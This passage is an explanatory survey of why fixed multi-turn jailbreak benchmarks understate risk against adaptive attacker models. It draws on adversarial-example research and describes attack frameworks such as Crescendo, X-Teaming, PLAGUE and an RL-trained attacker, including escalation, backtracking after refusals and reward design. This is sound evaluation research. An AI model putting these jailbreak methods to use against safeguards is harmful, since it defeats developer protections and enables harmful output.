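# Why multi-turn defense benchmarks go stale against adaptive attack agents

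## What is a multi-turn defense benchmark, and what would make it stale?

A multi-turn defense benchmark is a standard test of how well a language model resists being talked into harmful behaviour over a conversation. Most consist of attack dialogues that researchers wrote once, published, and now send unchanged to each new model. The result is the percentage of attacks that succeed, and a low percentage looks like evidence of safety. A benchmark is stale when that percentage no longer reflects what current attackers can achieve against current models.

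### Attacks, defenses and judges

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. A jailbreak is an attack in which the user gets the model to produce what its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions into a web page, email or document, and the model follows them when it reads that text while working. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. It calls planted instructions indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls a resource that the system takes in.

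A defense is anything meant to stop such manipulation. It can be part of the model's training, an instruction placed before the conversation, or a separate filter on inputs or outputs. Developers increasingly combine these defenses and add monitoring after release, which the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes as defence-in-depth. The target is the model together with its defenses, so the same model with and without an output filter counts as two targets.

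A benchmark needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for a forbidden string, or another language model with a grading instruction, and the choice can greatly change the reported success rate. In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) had three people label the replies to 100 attacks, then checked four existing automatic judges against those labels. A keyword matcher missed 39% of the harmful replies, the safety classifier Llama Guard missed 75%, and a classifier built on the older BERT model missed all of them. Many replies carried a warning that the plan was fictional, which misled the judges. Llama3-70B with a newly written grading instruction missed 6%. If a judge misses 75% of successful attacks, a true success rate of 80% is reported as 20%.

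Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* that text inserted into an answer can raise the score a model judge gives it, and that the size of the effect varies with the grading prompt and the judge model. They tested judges of translations, code and exam questions, so it is uncertain how far the finding applies to verdicts on harmful replies.

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or attack goals on which the attacker succeeds. An attacker who fails nine times on a goal and succeeds on the tenth has an ASR of 10% per attempt but 100% per goal. ASRs also reach policymakers. The International AI Safety Report, for example, noted that success rates for prompt injection had declined over time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer,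 or which attack is stronger, rest on ASRs that do not measure the same thing.

### The parts of a benchmark, and three fixed sets

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn jailbreaks, use a notation that fits most tests of this kind. The attacker has a harmful goal $x$ and faces a target $M$. At turn $t$ the attacker sends a message $q_t$, and the target replies with

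$$r_t = M(q_t \mid H_{t-1}),$$

where $H_{t-1}$ is the record of all earlier messages and replies. A judge reads the reply, or the whole conversation, alongside the goal and returns a verdict. A budget caps the turns, retries and queries that the attacker may spend. The dependence on $H_{t-1}$ is what makes the attack multi-turn. Each message can look harmless by itself while the accumulated conversation leads to an answer that the target would have refused if asked outright.

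A fixed attack set determines the attacker's moves before the test begins. *CoSafe* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) took 100 harmful prompts from each of the 14 categories of BeaverTails, a public collection of questions for safety research, and used GPT-4 to expand each prompt into a three-turn dialogue, making 1,400 dialogues in total. The last question refers to the earlier turns with a pronoun or a vague phrase, so the request no longer names its harmful subject. GPT-4 also wrote the assistant's first two replies, so the target writes only the final reply in each dialogue.

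Yu and colleagues also define ASR in their own way, as the share of items on which GPT-4 rated the reply in the dialogue as less harmless than the reply to the plain prompt. By that definition, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has an ASR of 30.5%. Yet the share of its replies that a separate classifier labeled harmful fell from 34.9% on the plain prompts to 11% on the dialogues.

*Red Queen* combines each of 40 scenarios with each of 1,400 harmful actions to make 56,000 items, most of them three to five turns long. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write the scenarios, in which the user poses as someone trying to prevent another person's crime. The actions again come from BeaverTails, and Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, counted only 656 distinct goals among them after merging near-duplicates. The target receives the complete script, and the judge assesses its answer.

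People wrote the attacks in the third set. In *SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025), annotators conversed with GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM, reading each reply before writing the next message to advance a chosen attack method. The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset likewise preserves attacks that people developed in conversation. *SafeDialBench* contains 4,053 dialogues of 3 to 10 turns in Chinese and English, covering 22 scenarios and 7 attack methods. Cao and colleagues then tested 19 models on the recorded histories. A judge scored the reply at every turn from 1 to 10, and the attack counted as successful if the lowest score in the dialogue was below 7. Baichuan2-7B-Chat had the highest attack success rate, at 69.6%. The annotators had adapted their messages to three particular chatbots, but those messages stayed fixed when the other models were tested.

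### Replay, live attack and repeated attempts

Replaying an attack means sending the attacker's messages again, unchanged. In the three sets above, the assistant's earlier replies also come from the recording. Some tests replay only the user's messages and let the target write its own replies, but then the next scripted message may respond to something the target never wrote. Replay is useful because every target gets the same input, anyone can rerun the test, and it costs little.

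A live test keeps the goals but produces the messages during the session, usually with an attacker model (a language model that writes the attacks). Zhang and colleagues distinguish offline attackers, which plan the whole sequence of messages beforehand, from online attackers, which write each message based on the conversation so far. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), which introduces an online attacker, calls an attack "sighted" if it writes each prompt after reading the target's reply. Even a newly written offline plan is as unresponsive to the target as a recording, unless a retry rule rewrites messages that fail.

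In both of these protocols, the attacker and target share one conversation. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) instead starts a fresh session for the target each round, while the attacker keeps its memory of earlier rounds. The benchmark has 21 scenarios, most of them about prompt injection or leaks of private data. In each round, the attacker model sends one input, then reads the output and the scorer's feedback before trying again, for up to 15 rounds. The attacker wins a contest if any round succeeds, and ASR@15 is the share of contests won. Across the three targets (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the attack success rate rises from between 0 and 1% after the first round to between 7.9% and 16.8% by round 15.

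These numbers depend on whether the attacker and the target can remember earlier rounds. On three scenarios, the attacker won 13 of 36 contests when it could see its earlier attempts and none of 36 when it could not, with the same number of tries. In another small comparison, a target that kept its own history lost 31.5% of contests, compared with 57.4% for one that started fresh each round. The label "multi-turn" does not specify whether either side had memory. The notation can also mislead, because ASR@15 refers to 15 linked rounds, while ASR@5 in *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) refers to five separate runs of up to 20 queries each.

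### What each protocol estimates

Let $D$ be a fixed set of recorded dialogues, and let $J(d, M)$ equal 1 if the judge finds that target $M$ gave a harmful reply to dialogue $d$, and 0 otherwise. A replay test reports

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fixed}}(M; D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} J(d, M).$$

Now let $X$ be a set of harmful goals, $A$ an attacker and $B$ its budget, and let $S(x; A, B, M)$ equal 1 if $A$ reaches goal $x$ against $M$ before the budget runs out. A test with an adaptive attacker, one that changes its attack in response to the defense, reports

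$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}(M; A, B) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} S(x; A, B, M).$$

For the same defense and the same goals, the adaptive figure minus the fixed one is the static-to-adaptive gap.

The fixed score is an average over particular texts, while the adaptive score counts successful searches. A search succeeds if it finds just one conversation that works, and an enormous number of conversations could serve a given goal. Refusing a recorded dialogue rules out only that dialogue and perhaps its close variants. Even blind repetition would raise the adaptive score above the fixed one. If each new attempt at a goal had an independent 2% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 64%. An adaptive attacker should do better because it chooses its next message based on how the defense behaved. The recorded dialogues also aren't a random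 sample of what such an attacker would send, since their makers usually finished them before the defense existed.

A developer who calls a target secure is making a claim about every attacker of some class, including ones that nobody has tried. In symbols, the claim is that

$$\max_{A} \; \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}(M; A, B) \le \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. A real adversary is free to use whichever method works best, so the average attacker is beside the point. Nobody can run every possible attacker, which means that each test puts a floor under the maximum and never a ceiling over it. Replay is one more attacker in this sense, and a very limited one. High success on replay is therefore bad news for a defense whatever else is true, while low success leaves the question nearly where it was.

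The lower bound on successful attacks rises as testers add attackers. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three attacker models and counted 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single model found, though the pool also included three times as many contests.

### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, a benchmark has 100 harmful goals and one recorded dialogue for each, and in every dialogue the user claims to be researching a novel. A developer adds a filter to a model and replays the dialogues. The filter blocks 98 of them, for a fixed ASR of 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval, about 0.6% to 7%, applies only to further dialogues from the same source.

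An evaluator then gives the same 100 goals to an attacker model and allows ten rounds for each. The attacker starts with the novelist pretext and, when the target refuses, rewrites the turns around other pretexts. It reaches 5 goals in the first round, 28 by the fifth and 41 by the tenth, so the adaptive ASR is 41% and the static-to-adaptive gap is 39 percentage points. The filter had learned to detect the novelist pretext, and the static ASR of 2% accurately measured how it handles that pretext. A stronger attacker might well exceed 41%.

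### Three causes of staleness

A benchmark can stop reflecting current attacks because defenses come to fit it, because its recorded dialogues do not suit new targets, or because attackers improve. The invented filter is an example of the first cause, and a real result in *Red Queen* may be another. Jiang and colleagues took about 11,200 dialogues that had succeeded as attacks, paired them with safe answers, and trained Llama 3.1 models to prefer the safe answers. The share of successful attacks fell from 37.9% to 1.3% on the 70-billion-parameter model and from 50.2% to 0.1% on the 405-billion-parameter model, with little change on general ability tests. None of the 5,539 test dialogues had appeared in training, but they came from the same dataset, and the training sample covered all 40 of its scenarios and all 14 of its categories of harm. The experiment shows that the models learned to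 resist attacks using this set of scenarios, but it did not test whether they would resist attacks using different ones.

Fitting can happen without bad faith, because developers tune against the tests they have and published dialogues can end up in training data. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) connect such problems to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also describe saturation, where scores are so close together that a test no longer distinguishes between models. Saturation and staleness often occur together, but they are different. If every target has an ASR of 1%, the set is saturated, which may be because the targets are robust or because the set is stale.

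A recorded attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defensive work. Jain and colleagues froze 62 successful attack sequences and replayed each one three times against each of the three targets. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the target they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% of trials on the other two. A newly released model could therefore get a low ASR on an old set simply because the attacks were made for a different model. Cao and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that *SafeDialBench* needs continuous updates to keep up with new models.

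Attackers improve as well, and Novikova and colleagues show this effect fairly cleanly because they compare attack methods on the same targets and goals. In their method, the attacker deletes a failed exchange from the conversation the target sees but keeps its own note of what failed and why. On goals from HarmBench, a widely used list of harmful behaviours, the best of three earlier attack methods achieved 15.6% of goals against GPT-4o within five runs. The new method achieved 42.2% under the same cap on queries.

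Fitting and mismatch both lower the ASR on the fixed set, and replaying the old dialogues against the model without its added defense helps to separate them. If the dialogues still work there, they suit the model and the defense accounts for the drop, through either real robustness or fitting. If they fail there too, the low ASR provides little information about the defense. Progress among attackers doesn't change the ASR on the old dialogues, even though the risk it represented grows, so only a test with a newer attacker can reveal the change.

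## What did research on adversarial examples establish about testing defenses?

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. The classic case is a photograph that an image classifier mislabels because of changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers were building and breaking defenses against such images years before they turned to chatbots, and many of the early tests had the same weakness as replay. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis has shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses to be ineffective.

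Suppose a classifier $f$ assigns an image $x$ to its correct class $y$. An adversarial example is an altered image $x+\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

The second condition caps the change to any single colour value. A common cap is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals can compute a gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats. This procedure, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the standard attack. Results are usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under attack. A low robust accuracy, unlike a low ASR, is bad for the defender.

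### Why testers let the attacker know the defense

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that anyone testing a machine learning defense should assume the attacker knows exactly how it works. They take this principle from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A defender may still keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. For example, the defense can draw new random numbers for each input, but it should not rely on adding a fixed random vector to every output, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing an output with the expected one.

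Researchers make this assumption mainly because a deployed defense stays in place while attackers study it, which gives them time to find rare faults that ordinary testing misses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it quickly.

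Testing a defense against an attacker with full access to the model is useful even though few real attackers have that access to a commercial model. A defense that survives a fully informed attacker should also survive one who knows less, but a defense tested only against the weaker attacker may still fail against the stronger one.

### Three rounds of broken defenses

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors of adversarial images, taken from seven papers, against three attackers. One attacker did not know that a detector existed, one knew the type of detector but not its parameters, and one knew everything. The uninformed attacker is the closest counterpart to replay, since it prepares its images against an unprotected classifier and submits them unchanged. Even against this attacker, six of the ten detectors performed much worse than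 their designers had believed. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One of these detectors was a classifier of handwritten digits trained with an extra class for adversarial images. It flagged 98.5% of the images that the uninformed attacker prepared. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly on this classifier, and every attack succeeded, with changes to the images only about 10% larger on average. In the terms used for language models, the ASR per attempt rose from at most 1.5% to 100%.

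A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed to withstand fully informed attackers, though without a mathematical proof. Seven of them relied on obfuscated gradients, which means that the defense kept the attacker from computing a useful gradient but left the adversarial examples where they were. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways in which this happens, and a remedy for each:

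- The defense includes an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real operation forwards but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- The defense makes random changes, so that a gradient from one run misleads. The attacker averages gradients over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation.
- The defense involves such a long chain of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable whose gradient behaves.

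With these techniques, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defenses that obfuscated gradients completely and one partially. One of the six resized each image at random and added a random border before classifying it. The published settings allow 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers had attacked only a small, fixed group of these, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack on a larger range as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged over random draws instead, and accuracy fell to 0.0%. The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients both trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness their designers had claimed.

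Researchers responded by testing their own defenses with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defense papers that did so rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way, and broke every one using only known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defense without asking what needed to change. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not estimate how often published defenses fail. But Tramèr and colleagues did report on every defense they initially selected, and all the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

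### One detector, before and after the attack changed

Among the thirteen was a detector from a 2019 paper called *The Odds are Odd*. Its designers expected adversarial images to be fragile, so that a little random noise would disturb the classifier's scores for them much more than for ordinary images. Let $z(x)_i$ be the score that the classifier gives class $i$, let $y$ be the class it predicts, and let $\eta$ be random noise. For each other class $i$, the detector computes

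$$T_i(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[z(x+\eta)_i - z(x+\eta)_y\right]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

and rejects the image if any $T_i$ exceeds a threshold. The term $s_1$ is large when noise often pushes the classifier towards class $i$. The term $s_2$ is large when the classifier is very confident in its original prediction.

The designers tested two standard attacks, and both failed. PGD makes the classifier as confident as possible in a wrong answer, which gives an abnormally large $s_2$. The other attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so it stops just past the boundary between two classes, where noise easily reverses the prediction, which gives a large $s_1$. The designers also adapted an attack to the detector's randomness by combining PGD with averaging over the noise. The averaging lowered $s_1$, but PGD still maximized confidence,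 so the detector caught most of the images by their large $s_2$. The designers claimed a detection rate of 71.4%.

Tramèr and colleagues worked out from the formula what a successful image would look like. The classifier should be about as confident as it is on an ordinary image, and about as steady under noise. They therefore took an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and altered $x$, within the same cap as before, to minimize

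$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2,$$

so that the altered image $x'$ received almost the same scores as the ordinary one. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When they also averaged this new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The search was still PGD and the permitted changes were no larger. What made the difference was the quantity that the attacker tried to minimize.

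### The method that came out of this work

A test starts with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, nobody can say what would count as breaking the defense. Attackers must also stay within the threat model to refute a designer's claim. If the designer claims robustness to input changes of a certain size, larger changes may be worth studying but do not refute the claim. Athalye and colleagues warn against making a defense appear robust by limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defense is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

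The attacker faces the whole system, including any step that cleans or screens the input, so testing each part separately can miss failures that arise from the combination. Stacking defenses does not necessarily help. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak image defenses were not much harder to beat than their individual parts. Attacking the whole system can also reveal very simple failures. One of the thirteen defenses used so much internal randomness that it misclassified unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the defense misclassified it.

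The tester then designs the attack by working out why existing attacks fail on this defense and changing them accordingly. In the detector case, this meant a new objective. Tramèr and colleagues recommend objectives for which a better value always means a stronger attack. They also found that a complicated defense often depends on one or two components, which a simple attack can target directly.

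The budget should keep growing until more of it makes no difference. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate stays where it was. Since different attacks may succeed on different images, they also recommend combining results image by image. Let $c(x,a)$ equal 1 if the classifier is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The score to report is

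$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \min_{a} c(x,a) \quad \text{rather than} \quad \min_{a} \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} c(x,a).$$

If one attack makes a classifier mislabel half the images and another makes it mislabel the other half, the expression on the right gives 50% accuracy and the one on the left correctly gives 0%. The same holds for language models, with harmful goals in place of images and attackers in place of attacks.

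An attack may fail because the defense is strong or because the attack itself is faulty. The attack is probably faulty if a single large step works better than many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed, or if an attacker without access to the model's internals beats one with access. An attack should also succeed more often when it is allowed to make larger changes, and it should always succeed when there is no limit. Carlini and colleagues also suggest running the attack on a similar model without the defense, where it should work. They warn that a useless defense could still satisfy every item on their checklist.

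### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defense takes expert time, and results from different experts are hard to compare. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offered a standard alternative called AutoAttack, which runs four algorithms with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and pursue different objectives, one looks for the smallest change to the image that causes a misclassification, and one searches at random without gradients. The defense fails on an image if any of the four succeeds.

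Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published classifiers without random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 points for 8. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

AutoAttack uses a fixed set of four algorithms to compute new images for each classifier, whereas a replay benchmark reuses the same attacks on every model. AutoAttack therefore avoids testing a classifier with attacks that were made for a different one. A designer can still build a defense that happens to defeat those four algorithms, so the benchmark based on AutoAttack includes further precautions.

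*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard of image classifiers that excludes three kinds of defense: classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, classifiers with random components, and classifiers that solve an optimization problem each time they process an image. All three tend to make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust, and no standard test handled them reliably. Croce and colleagues excluded them to keep the leaderboard's numbers trustworthy, but acknowledged that this could bias the results. They said they would lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appeared.

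AutoAttack can overestimate robustness even for accepted defenses. One entry used the k-Winners-Take-All activation function, which keeps only the largest values in each layer. Tiny changes to the image alter which values are kept, so the gradient is valid only in a very small region around each point. The designers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%. Croce and colleagues noticed that AutoAttack's random search had done much better than its gradient attacks, which is one of the signs of a faulty attack. They gave the random search 30 starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. AutoAttack now gives a warning when random search improves on the gradient attacks by more than 0.2 percentage points. On a related model with the same activation function, Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random points near the image at each step and reduced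 accuracy from a claimed 50% to 0.16%.

RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and ranks each defense by the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. On its leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, one entry would rank first with its AutoAttack accuracy of 75.28%. An attack adapted to its design lowered that to 73.10%, which put it second, behind a classifier with 73.71%. Another entry would rank fifth with its AutoAttack accuracy of 71.28%, but it ranks sixteenth because its lowest known accuracy is 64.20%. The leading classifier labels 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, so an attacker can still change its answer from right to wrong on about a fifth of the test images.

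*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) questions the standard, arguing that changes of 8/255 are so unrealistically large that even simple detectors catch almost all of AutoAttack's images, and that AutoAttack becomes less effective as image resolution rises. The resolution finding is a reason not to generalize from small images. The detector finding is weaker evidence because AutoAttack is not designed to evade detectors, and the digit classifier with the extra class also looked excellent against attacks that were not designed to evade detection.

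Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. *AutoAdvExBench* tested this by giving language-model agents the paper and code for a defense and asking them to break it. In March 2025, one agent broke 75% of 24 defenses rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 real implementations. A different model broke more of the real ones (21%) but fewer of the exercises (54%). Those models are now several generations old, so these results are an early baseline for automation rather than a measure of what agents can do today.

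### What changes with language models

Most of the method applies to language models with little change, and researchers followed it when they re-tested twelve language-model defenses in 2025. A threat model for a multi-turn attack would state the attacker's budget, what the attacker sees after a refusal, and which side keeps a record of earlier attempts.

The image results also show that a strong test needs an attacker that can diagnose the defense and change strategy, as well as react to the target's responses. PGD adjusts to the classifier at every step, but it failed against *The Odds are Odd* until someone worked out why and changed its objective. An attacker model that rewrites its next message after each refusal may also keep using a strategy that the defense handles well.

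Other parts of the method apply less well to language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on these models are harder to define, search for and score in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, later retitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

Image attacks limit how much the image can change, since turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. Jailbreaks have no such limit, because the developer does not want any input to produce the forbidden output. This makes defenses harder to compare and removes a useful check. A tester can raise the limit on image changes, $\varepsilon$, until every classifier must fail, so any attack that still does not succeed is faulty. Allowing more turns or queries in a text attack does not provide the same check, because no number of them guarantees success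 against a sound defense.

Searching for attacks is also harder with text than with images. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so an attacker can follow the gradient smoothly towards a better attack. Text consists of separate words and symbols, and a small step from one word does not generally reach another. Evaluators also have no formula for harmfulness to optimize, so they often maximize the probability that the reply opens with a phrase of agreement. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random, and it typically produces gibberish, whereas many successful attacks use role-play, persuasion or a gradual conversation.

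For images, automated attacks outperformed people and consistently found the worst cases. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that skilled people do better, finding attacks that algorithms miss. Their evidence comes from a 2024 study of human multi-turn jailbreaks, which predates the attacker models now in use. If algorithms do miss such attacks, a failed automated attack is weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for an image classifier.

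Scoring was simple for images because the classifier's answer either matched the true class or did not. There is no equally clear test for harmful text, and evaluators usually have a model judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that a defense can then score well by resembling the judge. In the extreme case, a developer could use the judge itself as an output filter and block everything it considers unsafe. The measured attack success rate (ASR) would then be zero, even if the judge missed some harmful replies. This is less of a problem for prompt injection when the attacker's goal is a specific action, such as sending an email, because a program can check whether it happened.

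Commercial models are harder to test because developers often change them without notice and outsiders cannot inspect their weights or filters. Rando and colleagues accept that layered defenses and some secrecy have protected users, but object that the same measures prevent rigorous and repeatable testing. Outside testers have to infer a defense's design from the model's replies, which makes it very difficult to run the fully informed attack that Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

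Rando and colleagues also discuss two reasons for optimism, and they question both. The first is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than defending image classifiers, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while a classifier has to label every input correctly. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are each harmless, so it is hard even to define what the model must never say. The second is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They think this may be true of typical attacks, but they see barely any improvement against the strongest.

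## How does a language-model attacker adapt to a defense?

An attacker model works in a loop. It writes a message, reads the target's reply, gets a score for how close the reply came to the harmful goal, and uses both when it writes the next message. The loop stops when the score passes a threshold or the budget runs out. If $x$ is the goal and $q$, $r$ and $s$ are messages, replies and scores, the attacker $A$ draws its next message from

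$$q_t \sim A(\,\cdot \mid x,\; q_{<t},\; r_{<t},\; s_{<t}).$$

An attacker can store what it learns in four places:

- The current conversation, which is lost when the attacker starts again.
- A memory of earlier attempts at the same goal, which helps it avoid approaches that failed.
- A library of successful strategies, which it can reuse on other goals and perhaps other targets.
- The attacker model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which training can change.

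### Learning within a conversation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced an attack called Crescendo. It opens with a harmless question related to the goal and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps, each building on what the target has just written. Russinovich and colleagues first ran the attack by hand, then automated it with GPT-4 as the attacker.

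GPT-4 also served as the judge. After each reply, it returned a verdict, the percentage of the task completed, and an explanation. A separate check looked for refusals. When the target refused, the program backtracked, as in Novikova and colleagues' method. It deleted the question from the target's conversation but kept it in the attacker's notes. The attacker could then rephrase, up to ten times per run.

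An experiment on Llama 2 70B shows how much Crescendo depends on the target's own words. Russinovich and colleagues used three messages to get the model to write a paragraph containing a swear word. They estimated success from the probability that the reply would open with a word of agreement. The last message had a 99.9% chance of success after the other two, but 17.3% without the first. When the last message named the swear word instead of referring back to it, the chance fell below 1%.

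Each message in a multi-turn attack depends on the particular target model's replies, which makes it hard to build a dataset of such attacks. Russinovich and colleagues therefore proposed using the automated attacker itself as the test. However, their program cleared the attacker's and the target's histories between runs, so ten runs at the same goal were ten independent searches.

### Learning from earlier attempts

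In *X-Teaming*, Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025) divided the attack among several models. A planner writes a varied set of plans for each goal, each with a persona, a context and a route from neutral topics to the goal. It sees its earlier plans so that it can avoid repeating them. An attacker model carries out a plan, and a verifier scores each reply from 1 to 5. The attacker moves to the next step unless the score falls, in which case an optimizer rewrites the message using the verifier's feedback, up to four times. The planner can also extend a plan that runs out too early. If the plan still fails, the attack restarts with a different one, as Zhang and colleagues describe.

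Rahman and colleagues measured how much planning and rewriting contribute against a version of Llama 3 8B that they had trained to resist multi-turn attacks. With ten plans and no rewriting, X-Teaming achieved 70.7% of its goals. Allowing one rewrite raised this to 92.7%, and two raised it to 97.6%. With three or four it was 90.2%, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise. Forty plans without rewriting also reached 97.6%, so on this target, trying more plans worked as well as repairing messages that had gone badly.

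That Llama model was trained on data from ActorAttack, an earlier multi-turn attacker. It learned to resist ActorAttack, which then succeeded on only 21.4% of goals, but X-Teaming succeeded on 91.8%.

*PLAGUE* (2025) describes an attack framework that adds a library and works in three phases. The attacker writes a plan, asks the plan's harmless-looking early questions, and then repeatedly attempts the goal itself. After each reply, a scorer awards up to ten points for relevance, compliance, practicality and detail, and sends the attacker its comments. If the score is low, the attacker backtracks. Another model summarizes older replies to keep the attacker's notes short.

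When an attack succeeds, the program stores the strategy and the questions that worked in a library. For a new goal, it looks up strategies that succeeded on similar goals and shows the attacker up to two of them as examples. An attacker could in principle use the same library against a new target.

*PLAGUE* measures the effect of each component by adding them one at a time to GOAT, an attacker that chooses from a fixed list of known techniques. The figures are the shares of HarmBench goals that the attacker reached, with two attempts per goal.

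| Components | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT alone | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Backtracking added | 47.0% | 24.8% |
| Scorer's feedback added | 59.0% | 25.7% |
| Planning added | 58.2% | 31.0% |
| Library added | 66.2% | 31.8% |

The library raised the attack's success rate by 8 percentage points against o3 and by less than one against Opus 4.1. Backtracking helped most against Opus 4.1, and feedback helped most against o3, so an attacker tuned on one target may be badly tuned for another. Replacing GOAT with Crescendo in the final phase, along with a few other changes, raised success against Opus 4.1 to 46.7%. *PLAGUE* suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on GOAT's attacks or its list of techniques. This is a guess, but it would fit the pattern seen with ActorAttack.

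### Learning in the weights

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, making outputs that earn a high numerical reward more likely. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA*, used it to train an attacker from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each harmful goal, the attacker writes a group of multi-turn plans. The training program runs each plan against a practice target, and GPT-4.1-mini rates the last reply on three scales from 0 to 1. The main part of the reward is

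$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Alignment} \times (\text{Risk} + \text{Detail}).$$

Alignment measures whether the reply answers the original harmful request, risk how dangerous the reply is, and detail how specific it is. Because alignment multiplies the other two, a long reply on the wrong subject earns little. For example, a detailed essay on the ethics of hacking might get 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail, which gives a reward of 0.05. A reply with 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 gets 0.765. Training then compares each plan with its group,

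$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and makes plans with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely. After training, the attacker needs no notes and no library.

### Planning every turn in advance

Feng and colleagues also had the attacker write all its messages before the conversation starts. In symbols, it draws the whole sequence at once,

$$(q_1, \dots, q_T) \sim A(\,\cdot \mid x),$$

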